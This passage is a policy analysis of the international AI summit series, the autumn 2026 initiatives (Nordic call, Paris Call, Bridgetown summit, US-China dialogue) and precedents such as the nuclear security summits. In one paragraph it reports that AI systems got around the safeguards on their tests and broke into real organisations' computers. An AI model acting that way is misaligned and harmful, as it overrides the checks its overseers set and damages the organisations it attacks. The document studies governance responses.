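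Poorer countries may have more to fear. High-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six, according to figures cited by the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. A country without one would struggle if an AI agent attacked its banks. Mia Mottley of Barbados complained in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* ("Guterres warns that AI will bring a historic shift of power").

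How much this objection matters depends on what the club decides. If the United States and China agreed to test their companies' models for help with biological weapons, Barbados would be safer even without a vote. On liability, though, countries that sell AI and countries that buy it have different interests. A group made up largely of sellers, with their companies in the room, has little reason to accept Mottley's demands for compensation and an off switch. The club could reasonably negotiate the testing of dangerous capabilities, but the countries that buy AI should have a say in who pays when it goes wrong.

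### A line that keeps moving

Velasco and colleagues also admit that a focus on advanced AI might create artificial divisions within AI governance. They argue that a dedicated track is still worthwhile because the most capable systems pose special problems and countries' rules for them are diverging.

The definition of advanced AI compares systems with the most powerful ones of the day, so a model drops out of the category when better ones arrive, even though its abilities haven't changed. A model that can help someone break into a bank today will still be able to in two years, when it will probably be cheaper and easier to get. A forum that looked only at the newest systems would stop paying attention to a model just as it reached more people.

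Poor performance in small languages usually counts as a problem of access, which the memo would put in Track 2, but it also affects the safety of the most capable models. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's Scientific Panel, said in Bridgetown that AI models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, Berliner Zeitung reported. A safety test in English may therefore show little about how the same model behaves in Yoruba.

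These are reasons to define advanced AI by what a system can do, as the Swiss parliamentary motions do, rather than by how it ranks among current models. They don't show that the category is imaginary. For example, only a few systems could plausibly give serious help to someone making a biological weapon.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"), he argues that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a world agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather the EU enforced its existing rules and the United States enforced its laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. He is right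 that governments could do this now, and that international talks can be an excuse for doing nothing at home. But his remedy would do little about a Chinese developer with no business in the EU or the United States, and it requires a US government that wants to prosecute its own leading firms.

### Does focus produce results?

The case for a narrow forum depends on the record of the two narrow summits. The expert report and the safety institutes that came out of them exist and do work. The promises made there are weaker evidence. Velasco and colleagues praised them before the companies' deadline. Most companies then failed to keep theirs in full, by one tracker's count, and ministers never delivered the promised risk thresholds.

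Defenders of the narrow agenda can plausibly reply that the promises lapsed because France changed it for the Paris summit, which was meant to be the deadline for both. But only two meetings, six months apart, had the narrow agenda, so nobody can tell whether a third would have made companies and ministers keep their promises.

Velasco and colleagues note in their memo that the early successes might owe as much to the personal effort of leaders in the host countries as to a narrow agenda, and that the early hosts had expertise in AI safety that later ones might lack. If so, a narrow agenda would achieve little under an uninterested host. There is good evidence that a narrow summit can get governments and companies to make specific promises, but much weaker evidence on whether they keep them.

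### Autumn 2026: four efforts outside the series

In the summer of 2026, AI systems, including models built by OpenAI and Anthropic, got around the safeguards on their tests and broke into real organisations' computers. Between 21 September and 23 November, governments responded with two joint calls, a special summit and an agreement between the United States and China.

| Effort | Date | Governments | United States and China | Companies |
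|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Neither signed at the launch | None signed |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Late September | The United States and China | Both | None |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 6 at first, 17 or 18 two weeks later | The US treasury secretary took part without signing; China was not on the list of participants | 10 signed at first |
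| Bridgetown Special Summit | 23 November | Hosted by Barbados and the UN | A senior US diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend | Took part |

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, launched the September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess it. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region can get expert help. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when a system crosses a capability threshold.

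Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison goes further than the text, since nuclear inspectors visit sites and count material, while the signatories ask only that states explore an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds.

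The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of Britain, France or the two AI powers. By late November, 32 countries and the Commission had reportedly signed. Norway has said that frontier AI safety will be its main priority when it chairs cooperation between Nordic and Baltic digital ministers in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

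*The Paris Call.* President Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video on 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) ("Macron brings together governments and technology companies to promote safety"), the meeting followed up on contacts between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian. The leaders of eight countries, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, took part, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and representatives of the UN and the OECD.

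The meeting produced a more detailed text than the Nordic one. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the work of the network of safety institutes. The tests would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons, and look for ways people could lose control of a system. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format. Developers promise to publish known risks, give qualified independent evaluators access and build in ways to interrupt their systems. Governments promise to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

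That last promise is close to what Mottley wants. The rest resembles the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies signed in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the French presidency's claim that such a text brought company commitments together for the first time. The press accounts of the Paris Call do not mention a level of risk at which a developer must stop, which was the most demanding part of the Seoul text. The French president's office announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

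Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone present, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) ("Countries and technology giants join forces for AI safety") gives the first list of signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States took part but were not on the list, and neither were Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The EU was not among the participants, although it writes the AI rules for three of the signatory countries, as dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* ("AI risks") noted.

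Support grew quickly, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as supporters, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That would make the voluntary principles a real constraint, but each government would have to write the condition into its own law.

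The special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November did not aim for a treaty or binding rules. Gill described the framework on AI risks that Guterres proposed there as a structure to help each country build its own safety institutions. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* ("Humanity must keep control of its own world"), Guterres asked governments to draw up the framework within a year, but his call at the close of the summit asked them to begin discussions.

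The hosts also gave time to the benefits of AI. Guterres has proposed a fund to help poorer countries develop AI skills and capacity, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing text names no donors. Brad Smith of Microsoft accepted that AI was sometimes moving faster than safety, and said it also had to spread more quickly in the global South. Like France and India, the UN could not hold a meeting on the safety of advanced AI without adding a second subject, though it kept safety in the title.

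President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a separate channel for reporting incidents. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to write "artificial intelligence" itself.

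The incident channel may be the most useful idea of the autumn, since the two governments could use it to explain an attack by a runaway system before either mistook it for an act of war. But the White House gave no start date, and neither side has said which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom. Trump played down closer cooperation on the day Xi got home. He said the United States was at least a year ahead and would not be "putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

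The two presidents met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the promised exchange. If it was, it shared an hour with trade, energy and Iran. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a warm mood and unresolved quarrels over American limits on chip exports. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

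The aggregator BigGo Finance reported an agreement on minimum guardrails in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Like Trump's talk of "joint guardrails", this is at most a statement of intent until one of the governments publishes details.

### Needed or bypassed?

The autumn's events support the case for treating advanced AI separately. Leaders who had spent two years widening the agenda returned to testing, incident reporting and loss of control as soon as AI systems had broken into real organisations. Signatories including Kenya and Kazakhstan wanted controls on systems that none of their companies build, so the demand extends beyond rich countries and campaigners.

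The same events are awkward for the summit series. France, which hosted the summit that reduced safety to part of one workstream, held its meeting on advanced AI outside the series and traced the meeting's origins to the G7. The Norwegian and Finnish call is addressed to companies, governments, regional organisations and UN member states, and contains no request to the summits. Britain, which started the series, is also looking to the G20. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Paris meeting that he wanted AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which goes further than the earlier signals about debt and finance.

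Defenders of the series can point out that the incidents happened in the sixteen-month gap between New Delhi and Geneva, when there was no summit to use. A technical meeting of ministers between summits, which Velasco and colleagues recommended, would have been a natural place to respond. But the gap only partly excuses the series. Macron held his meeting largely by video, as South Korea and Britain had done for the leaders at Seoul, and the troika of India, Switzerland and the Emirates could have called a similar one. The Emirates signed the Nordic call at its launch, but India and Switzerland were not among the first signatories of either text.

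The response outside the summit series did not bring everyone together either. The American treasury secretary met the companies in Paris, but China was not listed among the participants. The United States and China talked in Washington and Shenzhen without the companies or anyone else. The summits at Bletchley and New Delhi included both powers, the companies and others. This gives the summits an advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because both powers signed in New Delhi only after advanced AI had been dropped from the text. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen give little reason to think he would sign a stricter text in Geneva.

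The autumn's events also bear on the idea that small groups agree faster. Thirteen of the 20 countries that first backed the Nordic call are not on the memo's list of core members. Eight of the 16 core members, including the United States, China, Britain and France, did not sign at the launch. The governments most willing to act were therefore largely different from those with the most capable companies. The smallest group, the United States and China, agreed on a channel with no start date. An agreement on advanced AI seems to depend on whether those two governments want one, and inviting fewer countries would not change that.

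A core group might still be useful for the technical work, but its members would have to be chosen carefully. The Paris Call would base its evaluations on the network of safety institutes. China was not a member when Velasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that relying heavily on the network could make the Chinese feel excluded. A summit that included China could present the same evaluations to Beijing before they became a Western standard.

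The Paris Call, the Nordic call and the framework proposed in Bridgetown all involve independent evaluation and better reporting of incidents, but no one is responsible for coordinating them. A regular meeting on advanced AI could do that. The next opportunity is the Geneva AI summit, if the Swiss government acts on the parliamentary motions it has said it will accept.

The institution that Norway and Finland have in mind would call governments together when an AI system crossed a threshold, whereas a summit meets on a date that suits the host. It could therefore respond to the kind of incident that occurred between summits. But governments would first have to define the thresholds, a task ministers have had since the Seoul summit.

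## What would be lost if the summits ended?

After AI systems broke into real organisations in the summer of 2026, governments organised their response outside the summit series. The response might have been much the same if the series had already ended. Some critics go further and argue that the summits do harm.

### The case for ending

The most serious charge is that summits make voluntary promises look like regulation. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) made it in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an essay published a month before the New Delhi meeting by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. They argue that voluntary schemes can "create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as usual. A minister who brings home company signatures has something to show voters and less reason to propose a law.

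By one tracker's count, only six of the 16 companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit kept them in full. In New Delhi, the Indian government then announced new "frontier AI commitments" on sharing data about how people use AI and improving systems in neglected languages. Perrigo (2026) reports in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that these did not overtly mention the earlier summits' work on risk. A company could therefore let its Seoul commitments lapse, sign the new ones and appear to have promised more than before.

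Deshmukh and colleagues also complain that the summits' formal promises cover a narrow set of future risks and do little about jobs, competition or children's safety. Supporters of the Bletchley agenda complain that the summits have dropped those future risks, and both groups can fairly call the New Delhi text empty.

The summits also give companies a showcase. Perrigo, who covered New Delhi for Time magazine, thought the summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India as a diplomatic meeting, with AI companies announcing deals all week. About 150 academics attended, compared with many hundreds of people from industry, according to Nadesalingam in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* Prime Minister Modi held a round table with chief executives but offered universities nothing similar. In Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, Jeni Tennison,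 who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, points to Paris, where governments and foundations raised €400 million over five years for public-interest AI and France announced more than 250 times as much private investment.

Geneva also seems likely to offer companies a showcase, since the plans from two Swiss federal departments, UVEK and EDA, include a price list for sponsors. For CHF 250,000 or more, a "gold" partner gets a place on a panel in the official programme, six admissions to the core summit and two seats at a VIP dinner for top executives. For CHF 5,000, a "light" partner gets one admission. The summit sells no ordinary tickets, so these packages are in effect the only way to buy admission, while a campaign group has to wait for an invitation. The Swiss cabinet has since promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda, but giving them seats at the dinner doesn't break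 that promise.

The draft budget of December 2025 gives a similar impression, with CHF 575,000 for communications and visibility and CHF 85,000 for the working groups that prepare the summit's substance. These figures exaggerate the imbalance, because the departments use their ordinary budgets to pay the officials who negotiate.

Ministers' time is also limited, and critics think they could spend it better at home. Deshmukh and colleagues say that campaigns against the AI industry work best nationally, or even locally where companies want to build data centres, and they ask whether summits distract from this. Anton Leicht, a researcher who advises middle-sized countries to prepare for AI on their own account, reaches a similar view from a very different starting point. He argues in *What AI Summits Are For* that America and China will govern the technology for the foreseeable future and will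 fight off attempts by others to dictate its pace. Michael Kratsios of the White House gave him some support when he told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

If these critics are right, ministers from about a hundred countries spend several days each year on a text that does not bind AI companies and that the leading AI power will ignore when it chooses. Ending the summits would free those days. Governments could also no longer use a summit declaration as an excuse, and would have to explain what they themselves were doing about AI.

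### Who wants to end them?

Hardly anyone has openly proposed ending the summits. Deshmukh and colleagues come close when they ask "Should we even engage?", but the question is for campaigners, not governments. They answered it by organising public conversations timed for the New Delhi summit.

Other critics also stop short of calling for an end to the summits. Tennison and Nadesalingam both want the Geneva summit to do better. Leicht writes that "we're past peak summit", yet he still values a place where countries can exchange information about their national strategies and strike deals. After Paris, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote "It's over" in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, but he was lamenting the loss of the summits' role in coordinating on safety. The Morning Context's *What did India's AI Impact gathering achieve* concluded that the money, time and jet fuel "could just have been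 an email". The joke makes a serious point but isn't a concrete proposal. Chatham House called the New Delhi summit too crowded to advance governance, but endorsed the view that an imperfect summit is better than none.

Unnamed European officials told CSIS after the Paris summit that they were considering asking for no more summits, which is still the closest thing to an official proposal to end them.

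This silence is only weak evidence that the summits are valuable. Critics who attend get an audience for their criticism, and governments that want to host one day have no reason to attack the series. A government that called for an end now would also offend Switzerland and the Emirates. In 2025, UVEK and EDA considered not hosting. They concluded that this would save money and staff, but would disappoint Swiss companies and universities and lose Switzerland a chance to promote itself and Geneva. They listed no harm to AI governance, partly because other countries were ready to host instead, but their list does show what a host government counts as a loss.

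### Three offshoots and their paymasters

The work that began at Bletchley and Seoul has produced three lasting offshoots, and they depend on the summits to very different degrees.

| Offshoot | Who pays | Who runs it | Who receives the results | Without a summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Britain, which commissions it | Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec | The next summit, by custom | Likely to continue while Britain pays |
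| Network of AI safety institutes | Each government, for its own institute | The members | Mostly the members | Likely to continue |
| Seoul commitments | Each company, for its own safety plan | Nobody | Nobody since Paris | Already neglected; some laws now cover part of them |

The British government commissioned the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and placed its secretariat in the institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The secretariat is small, with eight people from the British institute and five from Mila listed in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and nine from the British institute in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The second update came out in November 2025, nine months after the Paris summit and three before New Delhi, so the secretariat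 can evidently work without a summit to aim for.

Governments are also connected to the report outside the summits. Representatives of thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations were involved in the interim version, according to the British AI Security Institute. Australia's member of the advisory panel comes from its national science agency, and the government publishes the report on its website, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*.

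A summit gives the report a deadline and a chance to reach ministers, but the chance is not always worth much. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of the new report to a back room. Chatham House noted that the United States did not back the 2026 edition.

The greater danger to the safety report is that the UK government changes its mind, because it could close the report alone by cutting a modest budget. The obvious substitute would be the UN's Scientific Panel, which Yoshua Bengio already co-chairs. But the Panel covers much more ground, and its report goes to a UN forum that the US government keeps its distance from. Some of the people who produce the safety report seem to want the summits to continue. Jonathan Barry and Benjamin Prud'homme, who work in its secretariat and so know the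 work well but also have a stake in it, co-wrote the 14-author July 2026 update by Velasco and colleagues, which asks for a more durable summit secretariat.

Britain's AI Security Institute says it is part of a government department and tests leading AI systems before their public release. Britain would want this work done with or without the summits. Leaders at the Seoul summit gave the network of institutes its political start, but the American government hosted the network's first full meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024.

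National governments' decisions affect the network more than the summits do. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and the network later dropped it from its own name. If the series ended, the institutes would lose a regular chance to report to ministers from many countries at once. But ministers can use the institutes' work in other ways, as the signatories of the Paris Call did in November 2026.

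The commitments that companies made in Seoul depended on the summits most, because the next summit was the deadline and nobody else had the job of checking. Britain's AI Security Institute tried to keep up the pressure between summits, and in September 2024 it announced a conference on the companies' safety plans. Companies did present plans at the time of the Paris summit, but in hotels around the city, at events that RUSI describes as hastily organised by the participants. The New Delhi commitments a year later did not cover the subject. Ending the summits now would therefore weaken the Seoul commitments very little, since two hosts in a row had already stopped following them up.

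Lawmakers have preserved some of what companies promised at the summits. Velasco and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the Seoul commitments, and a California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. These rules carry penalties, which the Seoul promises lacked, but they apply only to companies that do business in those places. A Chinese developer that stays out of both markets has made its promise only at the summits, and if they ended, there would be no meeting at which to remind it of that promise.

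### A meeting place for emergencies

Supporters of the summits often argue that governments may need them one day. Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much* quotes an unnamed international governance expert who said before the New Delhi summit, "Imagine if the series just ended." He thought that if something bad happened in 2029, everyone would want to meet and would be grateful to have a summit ready.

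Something bad happened only a few months later, and governments showed that they can quickly arrange a meeting outside the summit series when they want one.

Getting both leading AI powers, the United States and China, to attend is hard, and even the summits do this less well than their declarations suggest. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but Perrigo reported that it was nearly absent because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) treats the US endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures. If so, the weakness that critics dislike also keeps the United States involved, and Washington is less likely to accept a stronger replacement.

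The summits also bring in the heads of AI companies. Deshmukh and colleagues observed in January 2026 that these executives deliberately ignored other global forums. That has become less true since the G7 leaders hosted them for lunch and President Macron obtained their signatures, so the summits no longer have much of a monopoly on their participation.

Ending the summits would probably affect groups outside government most directly. Researchers from South Africa, India and Brazil planned to launch a Global South network on AI safety at the New Delhi summit, according to Transformer. A yearly symposium on public participation in AI began alongside the Paris summit and followed the series to India. Such groups time their events to reach the summit's visitors, and few could attract the same people alone. Governments have gradually widened these groups' role in the summits, though it is still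 limited, according to Hickok, Mohan and colleagues in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026), and that progress would stop if the series ended.

These groups would not escape corporate influence by moving to the UN. The UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva has a trade fair, as the New Delhi summit did. Almost half the speakers at AI for Good in 2025 came from technology companies, according to Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, and the event's organisers censored at least one prominent critic.

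### The nuclear summits, which closed on purpose

Governments have deliberately ended a summit series before. President Barack Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits in 2010 to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear weapon. Leaders from about 50 countries met in Washington, Seoul, The Hague and, in 2016, Washington again. Like the AI summits, the series had no treaty or permanent office and relied on voluntary promises.

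Promises made at the nuclear security summits were unusually easy to check, because a country either still had weapons-usable uranium or plutonium or had shipped it away. The summit dates also put pressure on governments. Ukraine, for example, sent out the last of its highly enriched uranium a few days before the 2012 summit.

In 2016 the leaders declared that the process was ending in its existing form and adopted five action plans, one for each body that would carry on part of the work:

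- the United Nations
- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)
- Interpol, the international police organisation
- the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a partnership led jointly by the United States and Russia
- the Global Partnership, a G7-led programme that pays for securing dangerous materials

About 40 countries also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group, whose officials would keep meeting to follow up on the promises.

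The work continued after the handover, but more slowly. The IAEA already had staff, money and a legal role, and it held ministerial conferences on nuclear security in 2016, 2020 and 2024. The 2024 conference ended without an agreed ministerial declaration. The contact group has continued to meet, usually at the level of officials. The Global Initiative suspended its activities in 2022 because its two leaders could no longer work together after Russia invaded Ukraine.

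The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that publishes an index of nuclear security, gives the best measure of the results. It counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012, 24 in early 2016, 22 by 2018 and still 22 in 2023. It reported in its 2020 index that improvement had slowed markedly, and in 2023 it found that security was getting worse in many countries.

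The end of the summits is probably one reason for this slowdown, but not the only one. Governments had dealt with the easiest cases first, so some slowing was likely anyway. Relations between Russia and the West had also collapsed, and summits could hardly have prevented that, since Russia had stayed away from the final one.

The nuclear security summits are not a very encouraging precedent for a planned end to the AI summits. When they ended in 2016, leaders handed their work to organisations that were already doing it, including the IAEA, which has inspectors and a treaty behind it. AI has no equivalent agency, although Norway and Finland have called for one. By 2016, countries had also spent six years shipping out nuclear material, whereas the AI troika would be handing over commitments that governments have not yet met, such as the risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul.

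The comparison also gives some reason for hope, because the promises that lasted best were those that governments had already carried out or turned into law. A country that had given up its uranium did not need another summit to keep its word, and a treaty amendment that the leaders had pushed governments to ratify took effect five weeks after the last meeting. The nearest parallels in AI are the EU code and the Californian law.

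### The democracy summits, which simply stopped

The Summit for Democracy shows what can happen when a series of summits ends without a plan. President Joe Biden held the first by video in December 2021 and invited more than a hundred governments. The United States and four other countries hosted the second in 2023, and South Korea hosted the third in March 2024. Governments made hundreds of promises on subjects such as corruption, elections and press freedom. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, kept a public database of them.

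When Biden left office in January 2025, no country had offered to host a fourth Summit for Democracy. Donald Trump had no interest in continuing the series, and that year he closed USAID, the aid agency that was to deliver much of the American contribution. By then South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had declared martial law and lost office. The series ended without a closing statement or a successor, and governments never had to account for their promises. Outsiders could still look up the promises but had no occasion to ask about them.

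The AI summits resemble the democracy summits in some uncomfortable ways. The host invites the guests, the promises are voluntary and cover many subjects, and outsiders check whether they are kept. But the democracy summits depended heavily on one American president, whereas the AI summits have continued since Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who began them, left office. Governments as different as India's and Switzerland's have wanted to host, and the United Arab Emirates has agreed to host in 2028. For the series to stop suddenly before then, two hosts would have to withdraw.

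### How often do international bodies die?

*Death of International Organizations* (2020), by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni of Cambridge University, examined more than 500 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 and found that more than a third no longer existed. Political scientists had once assumed that such organisations almost never disappear. In related work she found that organisations were more likely to die if they were young, had few members or lacked a strong central structure, and that outside shocks such as wars were often the final cause.

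In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray sorted economic organisations created since the Second World War by whether they still worked towards their goals. About half were alive in this sense and about a tenth were dead. Nearly four in ten were what she called zombies, which still held meetings and employed staff but made no real progress on the task they had been given. Gray found that an organisation was more likely to stay alive if it could attract capable staff and had some freedom from its member governments.

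Neither study covers informal summits, so these figures don't give the odds for the AI series. The organisations in both samples had founding agreements, and most had employees, who lobby to keep their jobs. A summit series has neither, so it should be easier to end. The AI series is also young and has no central structure, both of which Eilstrup-Sangiovanni links to ending early, although its wide attendance counts in its favour.

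There is also reason to expect the opposite. A summit series needs only one willing host government at a time, and the host gets the publicity, whereas a permanent organisation needs governments to fund it every year whether or not they benefit. Each host can also give the event a new purpose. The series could therefore continue for a long time because governments want to host it, without anyone asking whether it still did what its founders wanted.

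That makes Gray's category the more useful warning. Judged by the task the Bletchley signatories set themselves, the New Delhi summit already had some features of a zombie, since it drew a record crowd but left the original subject out of its declaration. The series would look healthy by attendance, budget or number of signatures, so governments that want to know whether it is still doing that task would have to check something narrower, such as whether anyone at Geneva reports on the Seoul thresholds.
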